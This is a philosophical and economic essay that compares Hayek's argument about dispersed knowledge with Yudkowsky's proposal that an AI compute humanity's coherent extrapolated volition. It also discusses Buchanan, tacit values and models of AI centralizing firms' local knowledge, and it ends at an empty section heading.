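# Hayek's Knowledge Problem and AI Models of People's Idealized Preferences

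## Idealized preferences and the proposal to compute them

A person's idealized preferences are what that person would want with more information, clearer thinking and longer reflection. Moral philosophers have long used the idea to explain what it means for something to be good for someone. In the early 2000s, it also became the basis for a proposal to build a very capable AI that would work out what people would want on reflection and act on the result. The proposal assumes that facts about people as they are now determine, at least roughly, what they would want in conditions they have never been in. Economists had already argued over a similar assumption when planners hoped to compute what a whole society should produce.

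"What a person wants" can mean what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would want if better informed. Economists call the preferences they infer from choices revealed preferences. What people say they want can contradict their choices. For example, a smoker who buys a pack on the way home may sincerely say they want to stop. What the smoker would want if better informed is harder to determine because nobody has observed it.

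The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrated the gap with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend to hand it to him, but the friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Fred has both chosen and requested the wrong box. In Yudkowsky's account, if the friend simply obeys, Fred will be disappointed and will predictably wish he had picked the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond and named box A only because he guessed. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A volition in this sense is an idealized preference, and extrapolation means deriving it from facts about Fred as he is now.

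The boxes are an easy case because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real one that most people skip the extrapolation and just say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then made Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and supposed that someone wants his view on how to program a safe AI. Fred would first need years of education. He would have to answer moral questions he cannot yet pose, and perhaps become more intelligent. Different educations would produce different Freds, who would probably write different programs, and it is unclear whether today's Fred would recognize any of them. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. For example, he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system is. Much of the dispute about idealized preferences concerns cases between these two,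 and how far the extrapolation can go while there is still a fact about what Fred wants.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should act on humankind's idealized wishes where these agree. The AI would start from detailed knowledge of people, possibly a complete readout of each brain, and extrapolate what they would want under better conditions. The 2004 text describes these conditions in four phrases.

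"Knew more" covers the diamond case, in which we correct the person's false belief and see what they then want. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, notice and prefer a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Their preference would change because they had thought further about facts they already knew.

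The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that a person disowns. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years. If he hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, although Fred actually decided on it. The AI's task is much harder here than in the diamond example, because it has to forecast years of psychological growth to know which of Fred's conflicting attitudes would win.

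The last phrase, "had grown up farther together", also requires the AI to extrapolate how people would influence one another, since nobody forms their views alone. Yudkowsky conceded that real-world social interaction is probably intractable to predict, and added that individual volition is no easier.

When asked how this could work, he described a model of each mind, as detailed as necessary. The AI would use it to approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into that mind or had the person think for a year, and what the person's opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. He wanted to frame the problem so that approximating the answer becomes "a question of simple fact". This is a strong commitment because it assumes that the person and the procedure already determine the idealized preference, at least in outline, and that the AI then estimates it.

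The AI is to act for everyone, so the 2004 text also has rules about how far people's extrapolated preferences must agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something about. As an example, Yudkowsky imagined that people's extremely distant future selves have an 80% probability of placing huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody now alive could follow. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

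### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how much to trust an extrapolation, and called them ad hoc. One is spread, which is unpredictability in the result. If the best possible forecast is a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow, the volition has spread, whether the cause is physical randomness, unknown facts or a calculation too large to carry out. Another is muddle, which is self-contradiction. For example, a person might not want the banana if given it, but complain indignantly if denied it. Better forecasting does not reduce muddle, because the conflict is in the person.

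Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person's present self. At a short distance, the person would readily agree on hearing the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, the person would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky put Fred's rejection of the murder here. At a long distance, the present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky set a much stricter limit for people dealing with other people. A helpful friend should not extrapolate past the point of ready agreement, and should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

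The AI would use these measures to decide when to hold back. Where the future course of humankind shows high spread, it should leave options open and wait for people to decide. When spread and muddle grow too large, it must not guess, but leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If human volition as a whole turns out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". Yudkowsky accepted that the AI might find that humankind wants nothing coherent, and he ruled out forcing an answer in that case. In a remark preserved on the LessWrong forum's wiki, he explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's volitions that agree, without assuming that they agree overall.

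These rules weaken the objection that nobody can foresee exactly what a person would come to think. Yudkowsky agreed that no amount of computing power would allow a perfect extrapolation in advance. He hoped for statistical results about whole populations, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposition, and thought these might be enough for what he called emergency first aid. Failing to predict one individual therefore does not defeat CEV, but high spread on nearly every question would. An AI that misjudged its own uncertainty would also defeat it, because the instruction to wait where spread is high protects people only if the AI can tell that it is high.

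Yudkowsky expected that reflection would often bring people closer together, because many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning. A forum post titled *CEV* argues the opposite. In its example, a Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbors in much the same way, so ideology is a poor guide to who is polite. But it is the best guide to what each would do with complete power over the universe. Idealization draws on people's ideals for such remote situations, so on this view coherence gets harder the further anyone extrapolates. Both positions rest on examples rather than measurements.

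Yudkowsky dated the 2004 text to May and expected it to stay current until late June. After two days he concluded that he had confused two purposes of CEV, though he thought the text was still close to right. The first purpose is to serve as an initial step, which finds out what arrangement people's idealized selves would want and can then be replaced by it. The second is to serve as a lasting world to live in. He moved the rules about degrees of agreement, including the cheesecake reasoning, mostly to the second purpose, because as part of the first step they could make the initial design too hard to replace.

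*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the explanatory website Arbital, still presents CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it, although people sometimes think Yudkowsky gave the idea up. The article, to which he added a note in 2023, also calls CEV far too difficult for anyone's first attempt.

### A procedure in place of a list

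CEV belongs to a family of proposals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called indirect normativity in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 14* summarizes his contrast between this approach and direct specification, in which designers figure out what people value and write it into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. Under indirect normativity, designers specify a way of finding out what people value and leave the hard intellectual work to the AI. Bostrom had already argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could surpass humans at ethics to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well, but that its designers would still have to set its original motivations.

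One reason to specify a procedure instead of a list of values is that any list preserves the errors of whoever writes it. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks with such a machine would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. A procedure may also be easier to agree on. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to settle the question by experiment, and people with opposed moralities might similarly accept a method before they know its result.

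The designers still have to choose the method, and their choice may decide the outcome. Yudkowsky granted that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each satisfactory by its own standard. He accepted this, provided that the result was a good place to live. This is a larger concession than he made it sound for anyone who hoped the procedure would discover what people really want.

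Recent work often keeps idealized preferences as the goal without trying to compute them. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI to human aspirations, also prefers an idealized target to revealed preferences, but objects that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes fixed minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, and argues that people can already check accuracy and competence against outside facts, unlike the output of CEV. The objection is somewhat too strong, since Yudkowsky wanted action only where broad agreement was predictable, but the paper is right that CEV's output can't be checked this way, because nobody can compare a computed volition with the real one. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues want AI to support human flourishing while users and communities decide what goals it pursues. A person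 might authorize a system to help bring their daily actions into line with higher-order goals that they supply themselves.

### What a model might predict

A claim that an AI can predict what people want may be about their present answers, their later preferences or their idealized preferences. Present answers are what a person would choose or say today. Later preferences are what the person will want in the future, such as next year or in old age. Idealized preferences are what the person would want after longer, better-informed reflection, whether or not that reflection ever happens.

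In the box example, the second and third targets coincide. Fred asks for box A today, will wish for box B after he opens box A, and would choose box B if he knew. A model that imitated him perfectly would also ask for box A. Predicting a person's present answers accurately includes predicting their mistakes, so a model can score well on those answers and still fail completely to predict what Fred would want if he knew better.

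People's later preferences can also differ from their idealized ones, because people change through fatigue, pressure or illness as well as through learning and argument. Arbital applies this point to a whole civilization. An AI cannot simply forecast what people will believe in a thousand years and treat that as their considered view, because its own actions would affect what they come to believe, and they might by then have ruined their judgment while trying to modify their brains. Even an accurate forecast could therefore fail to show what they would want on reflection.

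The available evidence also differs. A researcher can test a prediction of present answers by asking the person, and a prediction of later preferences by waiting and asking again. No one has met the full conditions for idealized preferences, so researchers must rely on partial stand-ins, such as people who have learned more or deliberated longer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws a related distinction among deciding what the target should be, determining what humans actually want, and coping with a target that changes over time. The paper notes that even determining what humans want is hard, because behavior gives only incomplete evidence of their underlying values.

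Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there is one grand theory of morality for everyone to find, and expected that people would have to reach the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He meant CEV to extrapolate that process, which assumes that an AI can tell where it leads before anyone has gone through it. Better evidence might not resolve doubts about this assumption.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could hold all the knowledge a society depends on, because it is scattered among people, partly unspoken, and partly created only as they act. The same may be true of what people value. If so, an AI would lack some of the inputs it needs to compute their idealized preferences, however much computing power it had.

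## Hayek's argument against planners and its claims about people's ends

Hayek made his case during the socialist calculation debate, in which economists disputed whether a government that owned every mine, machine and factory could decide sensibly how to use them. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that it could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* gives the example of a planner choosing between copper and platinum for wire. A manufacturer in a market would compare their prices. If the state owns all the metal, nobody trades it, so it has no market price and the planner cannot tell which choice would take more away from other production. In a 1922 restatement, *Economic Calculation under Socialism*, Mises allowed that people might still act rationally in small matters. In a passage that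 the Online Library of Liberty reprints, he added that counting physical quantities could at best work for consumption goods, and would fail for the materials and machines used to make them.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange credited Mises with making socialists face the problem, but answered in the 1930s that a central planning board could set prices itself. It would raise the price of anything that ran short, lower the price of anything that piled up, and tell factory managers to treat the prices as fixed.

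Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the dispute from how a planner would calculate to how the planner would get the facts. If someone had all the relevant information, had a given system of preferences and had complete knowledge of the available means, the rest would be a matter of logic. Hayek argued that nobody is ever in that position, and that economists overlook this because they call such facts "data", or givens, without asking who has them.

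Hayek made the same point against Joseph Schumpeter, who had argued that consumers who value finished goods thereby also value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that one valuation can follow from another only for a mind that knows all the facts, including the conditions of supply. This is doubtful as logic, since premises imply a conclusion whether or not anyone knows them all. But the practical point still holds, because the facts may determine what an economy should produce even if nobody can work it out. Similarly, Yudkowsky could be right that what people would want on reflection is a question of simple fact, and an AI could still lack the facts it needs to answer it.

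### What the price of tin conveys

Hayek used the example of tin to explain his alternative. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, it becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who use tin see the higher price and use less. Some switch to a substitute, whose price then rises too, so its users also economize. The adjustment spreads through the economy although very few people know what set it off. Hayek thought it significant that people do not need to know the cause, because the right response is the same in both cases.

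Tin users do not need to know what other people want the tin for. A toymaker who gives up tin because canning companies will pay more for it accommodates the wants of people who eat canned food, without learning what those wants are or whether anyone would endorse them on reflection. An AI that had to compute idealized preferences would need the information that the price system lets people do without.

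### Why a planner could not collect the facts

Hayek's argument combines several claims about knowledge that would need different remedies. The central claim of the 1945 essay is that knowledge is dispersed. His examples are a shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities, and someone who notices an idle machine. Each has a fragment of knowledge that others lack. Hayek accepted that a planner could, in principle, overcome this by gathering the fragments. He called it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could reach the market's solution.

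A planner who gathers facts as statistics loses some of them, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details, and those details may determine what someone should do with them. The political theorist Jonathan Benson (2024), in *Epistemic problems in Hayek's defence of free markets*, reads the 1945 essay as also claiming that some economic knowledge is tacit. Hayek did not use that word there, and the shipper could presumably describe an empty hold to anyone who asked. He came closer to the idea in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), where he argued that people could not recite most of their useful abilities in detail or report them to a government agency. Much of what they know is how to spot an opportunity, and they can use this ability only when prices show them what others are looking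 for.

Knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that a factory keeps running because people adjust every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. He thought national statistics look so much steadier than the events behind them because people constantly make these adjustments, not because random changes simply cancel out. Yudkowsky hopes that an AI could predict whole populations even where it could not predict individuals. If Hayek was right, such forecasts may hold only while people keep making adjustments that the forecaster cannot see.

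The remaining claim is that some of the facts do not exist until people deal with one another. In 1968 Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused, including which things are scarce and even which things are goods. "Discovering" could mean finding what was already there, as when a trader finds surplus stock, but a shopper who decides to buy a product after seeing it sell out may have formed a new preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hayek's argument the stronger reading, that the information a planner would need does not exist before buyers and sellers make their decisions, so no computer could contain it. Hayek's own lecture fits this reading badly. He conceded there that an economy could produce more than the market does if one computer held all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire, and he would have had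 no reason to concede this if he thought the knowledge did not exist.

### Ends that only the individual knows

In a 1945 essay, Hayek wrote that people use resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". He says little else about ends there. He treats them much like idle machines and surplus stock, as things that already exist and that someone knows about. A planner lacks this information, but the person has it and could perhaps share it. The relative importance of ends is harder to share than the ends themselves. Most people can say that they care about their work and their children, but they may not know how much of one they would give up for the other until they have to choose.

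Hayek's claim that knowledge is dispersed is much weaker when applied to a single person. The knowledge that an economy uses is spread across millions of people, but most of the facts about what Fred values are in Fred, and the brain readout that Yudkowsky imagined would collect them in one place. Dispersal becomes a serious obstacle again when the AI must work out how people would influence one another as they "grew up farther together", because it then needs such facts about everyone involved.

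Without a readout, an observer has to rely on what people do and say, and purchases are poor evidence of ends. Benson borrows the case of someone who buys cookies from a Girl Scout. The buyer may like thin mints, want to support the organization, hope to look generous, know the girl's family, or hate turning a child away. Several of these may be true at once, and the sales record is the same in every case. Asking the buyer helps only if they know their own reasons.

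### Knowing one's own values without being able to state them

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot fully put into words. Benson quotes his phrase that we "know more than we can tell". One of Polanyi's examples is that a person can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to explain how. Hayek cited Polanyi in "The Creative Powers of a Free Civilization", a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). There he counted habits, skills, emotional attitudes, tools and institutions as knowledge because they have adapted to experience that the people who rely on them may know nothing about.

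A person might know their own values in this way. For example, a woman might turn down a better-paid job because it feels wrong for her, without being able to say why. If she has refused similar offers before and never regretted it, she seems to know something about what matters to her, even though she could not have written it on a questionnaire.

A cyclist shows that she knows how to ride by staying upright, but no similar test shows whether the woman's refusal expresses something she values. It may instead come from a timidity she would be glad to lose, and the two could feel the same to her. Yudkowsky's Fred made this kind of mistake when he took his hatred of Steve for concern about Steve's victims. Hayek accepted that some habits outlive their usefulness and become obstacles. An AI that learned all of a person's unspoken responses would still have to decide which of them express values.

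Tacit knowledge is also easier to learn by some methods than by others. A planner who relies on forms and reports cannot learn what people are unable to state, but someone who watches them may. A riding coach, for example, can see what a rider is doing wrong before the rider can feel it. Face-recognition software likewise learned from examples, without anyone writing down the rules that people use. Tacit values are therefore a good reason to distrust surveys, but a weaker reason to think that no model could capture what a person cares about. But watching people would not reveal values they have yet to form.

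### How new wants spread

In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek extended his argument from means to ends. He wrote that in a free society people's goals are open, so new aims can appear among a few individuals and later become the aims of most. He saw the conscious mind as a product of the civilization it grew up in, and thought it could not foresee its own advance. He argued that we let many people try different things to bring about "the emergence of what we shall want when we see it".

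In the book's next chapter, Hayek explains how this happens with goods. At first only a few people can afford a car, a refrigerator or a flight. Their spending pays for the experiments that eventually make these things cheap, and their example gives other people something new to want. Hayek thought that only people who are already ahead can see what there is to want next. He used this to defend inequality, and argued that even a planned society would have to appoint some people to try new things before the rest. A reader can reject his defense of inequality and still accept his account of where wants come from.

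He returned to the subject in 1961, in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, a reply to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Galbraith had argued that if production creates the wants it satisfies, those wants cannot be urgent. Hayek agreed that people learn nearly all their wants beyond food, shelter and sex. He noted that nobody felt a need for literature before anyone had produced it, but he saw no reason to think his taste for Jane Austen less important because it did not originate with him. He wrote that, outside their settled habits, people tend to find out what they want by looking at what their neighbors do and at goods on display, and then choosing what they like best.

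Hayek granted that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He denied that any producer could, because each one competes with many others and with the example consumers set for one another. His defense of learned wants therefore depends on people being influenced by many sources. That condition might not hold if a single AI advised most of a population.

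This account of how wants spread leaves more room for prediction than Hayek supposed. If most people come to want what a few already have, a forecaster can watch the few to help predict what everyone else will want. Similarly, a model could estimate whether someone who has never read a novel would enjoy Austen by drawing on the reactions of readers like her. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by asking what she would want if she "knew more". The few who go first are harder to predict. There is no evidence about how people respond to an art form that does not exist, so the forecaster would have to invent the art form before estimating who would like it.

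Hayek also questioned whether calling the new state of affairs better than the old one has a clear meaning, because people's wishes change along the way. The same doubt applies to extrapolation. If years of education change Fred's standards as well as his beliefs, the educated Fred will judge his new values by standards he acquired from that education.

### Buchanan's stronger claim

Defenders of markets, including Hayek, have often conceded that an all-knowing designer could reproduce the market's results, and that markets are necessary only because no such designer exists. In *Order Defined in the Process of Its Emergence*, the economist James Buchanan (1982) objected that this weakens the case for markets by resting it only on a shortage of information. It also implies that people already have complete utility functions, which rank everything they might choose, and that they merely consult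 these when they trade.

In Buchanan's view, people face genuine choices. An economist can later describe those choices as if the person had been maximizing some function, but the person generated that function by choosing. People do not know what they will choose until they enter the process. Buchanan concluded that even an omniscient designer logically cannot know, unless we rule out free will. If he was right, no amount of data or computing power would let an AI work out such preferences in advance.

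People's ignorance of what they will choose does not show that nobody else could know. A woman may agonize for a week over a job offer while her friends know from the start that she will take it. Buchanan needs his other premise, that the preference does not exist until she chooses, to conclude that nobody could know it beforehand.

That premise is not enough either. The product of two very large numbers may not be written down anywhere until someone multiplies them, but the numbers already determine it. Similarly, a person might have to go through the process to arrive at a preference, even though earlier facts about the person and the situation determined where the process would end. A designer who knew those facts could then predict the preference before it existed.

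Buchanan can block this only by assuming that earlier facts do not determine what people choose, which he does when he mentions free will. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, think a choice can be free even if earlier facts determine it, so they could accept everything Buchanan wrote about the market and still reject his conclusion. Someone who shares his view of freedom has already granted that nobody can know choices in advance, so the argument largely assumes what it is meant to prove. Even on that view, the argument rules out only certainty. If choices are partly open, a designer might still know how likely each one is, and this is how Yudkowsky proposed to treat unpredictable preferences.

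Mario Rizzo, another economist in the same 1982 *Reader's Forum*, defended a more modest position. He argued that people cannot predict their own later decisions, so no theory should describe them as foreseeing the social order that those decisions produce. He held that economists can explain the general pattern that will emerge but not the particular result, much as Hayek had said in 1968. Rizzo also argued that if causes strictly determined their effects, time would add nothing and every social order would have existed from the beginning. This is a mistake, because water takes time to freeze even if physical laws determine that it will. His modest claim does not depend on this argument, but it concerns what participants can foresee and leaves open what a well-informed outsider could foresee.

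Buchanan made another argument that does not depend on prediction. He distinguished between judging a result by its content and judging it by the process that produced it. If an allocation of goods has merit because people reached it through voluntary exchange, the same allocation would lack that merit if a designer imposed it. One could similarly hold that a person's considered view has authority over their life because they reached it themselves, so that even a perfect forecast of the view would be no substitute for it. This is a moral claim and needs a moral defense. It could show that an AI should not act on computed values, but not that it would be unable to compute them.

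### Prices are not reflective values

Even if Hayek was right about production, extending his argument to values requires further argument, because prices reflect only what people are willing and able to pay. A rich person's whim can raise a price more than a poor person's need, and a smoker who wants to stop still adds to the demand for cigarettes with every pack bought. Hayek himself said in his 1968 lecture that the market does not in general ensure that the ends most people regard as more important come before less important ones, and that it follows no single ranking of ends. The market helps people pursue the ends they have with the money they have, so it is not already a decentralized way of doing what an AI would do if it computed people's idealized preferences.

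Anyone who extends Hayek's argument to values would have to identify something that conveys information about them, as prices do for tin. One candidate is esteem. In *The Creative Powers of a Free Civilization*, Hayek listed expressions of moral and aesthetic esteem alongside prices as signals that let people benefit from others' experience. Esteem covers matters that people do not buy and sell, but it has no common unit, and people may show it out of fashion or fear.

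In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, the philosopher Jan Gogoll (2026) argues that organizations have no equivalent of prices for ethical knowledge. In one of his examples, a developer knows that the software keeps people's data for 72 hours after they ask for it to be deleted, while others in the company know who the users are and how vulnerable they may be. Budgets and performance targets give managers a rough signal when a project wastes money, but they have no comparable signal of the loss of privacy before it does harm. Telling developers to report anything ethically important does not solve this, because they may not know enough to recognize it. Gogoll's argument shows that dispersed knowledge about values can go unused even when everyone involved means well, but because he writes about software companies, it does not show that a whole society lacks such signals.

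Markets also test companies' judgments, since a company that misjudges its customers loses money. Karen Vaughn, who also wrote in the 1982 *Reader's Forum*, observed that moral ideas have no comparably clear test, so progress in moral knowledge may be as hard to define as it is to observe. Hayek had already answered in 1960 that groups with the "wrong" beliefs eventually decline. He also warned against inferring what our values ought to be from the fact that they evolved. That warning is sound, and it weakens his answer, because a group can prosper for centuries with beliefs that its members would reject if they thought about them longer.

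### Ignorance on both sides

Benson raises a further problem from within Hayek's own theory. On one influential reading, Hayek judged institutions by whether they improve a randomly chosen person's chances of achieving their ends. He thought free markets passed this test without anyone having to measure how well off people are. Benson argues that this works only when trade affects nobody except the people trading. If a factory pollutes a farmer's land, both the unregulated market and a regulation limiting the pollution will help some people pursue their ends and hinder others. To find out which arrangement does more for people's chances, someone would have to know how much each effect matters to the plans of the people it touches, and Hayek said that no outside observer could know this.

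Benson grants that even under Hayek's premises, we can tell that climate change has greater potential costs than acid rain, and acid rain greater costs than litter on a path. Comparisons are harder when the alternatives are closer, and Benson thinks this happens often because nearly everything people buy involves some greenhouse gas emissions. One reply is that we should keep the free market when we cannot tell whether regulation would improve on it. Benson answers that, by the same reasoning, a country with heavily regulated markets should keep them regulated. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) makes the related point that if the consequences of innovation are inherently unpredictable, it is unclear whether competition to innovate serves the common good.

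Hayek partly anticipated this in 1968. He accepted that nobody can test how well competition discovers facts without knowing those facts in advance. His evidence was the history of civilization, which he thought showed emphatically that societies relying on competition have discovered more than others. Benson allows this kind of coarse comparison. It may be enough to justify preferring markets to full central planning, but it cannot settle how much to regulate a particular market.

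The same difficulty faces anyone who uses Hayek to argue that people should work out their values for themselves because no AI could know them. If what people would want on reflection is so hard to know, the critic cannot know that living, arguing and choosing will bring them closer to it. The critic could weaken the claim and say we know enough to see that ordinary reflection usually goes well. But an AI could use that knowledge too, and might then make some useful predictions. The critic could instead argue, as Buchanan did about markets, that the process matters whatever its result.

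## Economic models in which AI takes over local knowledge

Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot because a planner could not obtain what they knew. AI would weaken this argument if it could learn what a shop manager knows and pass it on to someone else. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) worked out the consequences in a mathematical model of who should own a firm's assets. Their model is about firms, but it shows which assumptions about knowledge the case for local control depends on.

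### Two cafés and a headquarters

The model has two local managers and a headquarters. In one of the paper's examples, the managers run cafés in a franchise. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés' equipment. Each then decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds. Ownership matters because it determines what each party could earn without the others. A manager who owns her ovens can still sell food if she falls out with the franchiser, so she has more reason to learn local tastes.

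Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. Each party receives the average amount it adds when the parties join the business one at a time, taken over all six possible orders. The managers cannot team up without headquarters, so in the three orders where a manager arrives before headquarters, she adds only what she can produce alone. In one order she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in two she arrives last. What she adds by arriving last is the same whoever owns the equipment, so only the other four orders affect the comparison between owners.

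The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters can direct both cafés' equipment instead of just one café's. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the one-café value that the manager could achieve without headquarters.

Suppose a manager's extra effort is worth 1 when she works with headquarters and has one café's equipment. If she owns that equipment, her incentive is 1/6 + α/2, where α is local autonomy, leaving out the part that is the same under both arrangements. If headquarters owns everything, she can earn nothing alone, but her effort is worth more when she joins headquarters, so her incentive is λ/6. Central ownership therefore motivates her more when λ is greater than 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 when α is 0.2. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns everything. Above the threshold, everyone invests more under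 central ownership, and the total surplus, meaning output minus the cost of effort, is higher (Proposition 1). Central ownership can also be better below the threshold if headquarters' own investment matters enough.

### When the knowledge can move

Proposition 1 leaves out local knowledge. To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add each manager's knowledge as a separate asset and assume that a café's equipment is useless without it. They first suppose that only the manager can hold this knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both cafés' ovens, when it works with one manager it cannot use the other café's ovens, because only the absent manager knows how to use them profitably. Central ownership therefore brings no coordination gain, however large λ is, and it takes away what the manager could earn alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude in Proposition 2 that the surplus is higher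 when managers own the assets that go with their knowledge.

For example, take a chain with local autonomy of 0.2 and a coordination gain of 2. A manager who owns her ovens has an incentive of about 0.27. If headquarters owns them and her knowledge cannot move, her incentive falls to 0.17, so she should keep the ovens. Now suppose an AI learns what she knows from sales data, recordings and transcripts, and headquarters can use that knowledge. Headquarters can then hold both the ovens and the knowledge, which restores the coordination gain and raises her incentive under central ownership to 0.33. Headquarters is now the better owner, although the customers and the benefits of coordination have not changed.

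Headquarters must also be able to use all this information. With N managers and a headquarters that can process information from K cafés, the threshold rises to (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)) under Proposition 3. In a chain of 100 cafés with autonomy of 0.2, the coordination gain would have to exceed about 12 if headquarters could process information from only ten cafés, but about 1.2 if it could handle all of them. AI that handles more information therefore favors central ownership even if it learns no new tacit knowledge.

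Some firms centralized decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough, which cookies to emphasize and when to hand out samples. Headquarters did not need to know why anyone wanted the cookies, just as Hayek's tin users did not need to know why tin had become scarce. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that US retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Chains may have grown for many other reasons, so the cookie example is better evidence that computers can help headquarters make decisions for local stores.

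### What gets lost in the transfer

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. He says a franchiser knows a great deal about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. AI could give a café owner the franchiser's expertise and let her run the business alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move from headquarters to local owners, but still expect control to be centralized where coordination matters enough.

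Goldfarb's reversal also suggests another way to help Fred, who asks for the wrong box. An AI could tell him that the diamond is in box B, so that he asks for that box himself, instead of collecting facts about him in order to choose for him. This would not help if Fred needed decades of growing up rather than a piece of information.

Goldfarb also doubts, with good reason, that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Davidson argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (2024) that planning inside a company works only because markets outside it supply prices. The café chain can look up the price of flour and see whether it is making money, which Mises's planner could not do.

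The model also makes the transfer of knowledge too easy. *Context Engineering*, a blog post by cpwalker, who builds AI systems for companies, criticizes Brynjolfsson and Hitzig for treating it as complete, free and without loss. The post describes a startup that accepted risky contract terms for three years because it needed customers. An AI given all those contracts would conclude that the company considers such terms normal. The lawyer who was there knows they were compromises, but she could tell the AI only if someone realized there was something to ask her about. Records of a person's choices have the same defect, because they include what the person settled for when short of money or time.

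AI could also reduce the supply of knowledge it draws on. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which people who learn for their own purposes also add to what everyone knows. AI agents give them less reason to learn, and in the worst case society gradually loses its useful general knowledge. If something similar happened with values, people who let an AI work out what they want might stop doing the reflection it could have learned from.

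### Drivers, bankers and judges

Engineers have built self-driving cars that work well, although driving long seemed a good example of knowledge that people could not hand over to a machine. Polanyi had argued that no schooling in the theory of cars could replace a driver's skill. That may still be true, because the cars did not learn to drive from such a theory, but it was wrong to infer that a machine could never acquire the skill.

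The Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won’t fix central planning* concedes the point about cars but denies that it extends to markets. Driving takes place in a physical setting with a narrow range of possible actions. The essay contrasts this with a bank manager meeting a local business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how his behavior differs from previous meetings. She also asks the questions, knows the town and will suffer if she misjudges him. The essay argues that she is interpreting what people mean, and that more computing power has no bearing on this ability.

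That conclusion is too strong. A bank could record such meetings and train a model to predict which borrowers will repay, and the model might predict this better than the manager even if it processed the meetings differently. The essay is more persuasive about the choice of data. Someone has to decide whether to record the handshake or the pauses, and a system trained on the transcript alone cannot recover them. A bank can at least check its model against loan repayments, but there is no similar record for checking a model of people's idealized preferences.

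Bail decisions offer some evidence on how much local knowledge is worth. *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (Conversable Economist, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who reports that algorithms outperform 90% of judges, while the best 10% of judges outperform the algorithms. Sunstein thinks the best judges notice things about the defendant or the circumstances that are missing from the algorithm's data. If so, Hayek was right that such knowledge exists. But most judges also see the defendant and still do worse than the algorithm.

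### Knowledge that people create by acting

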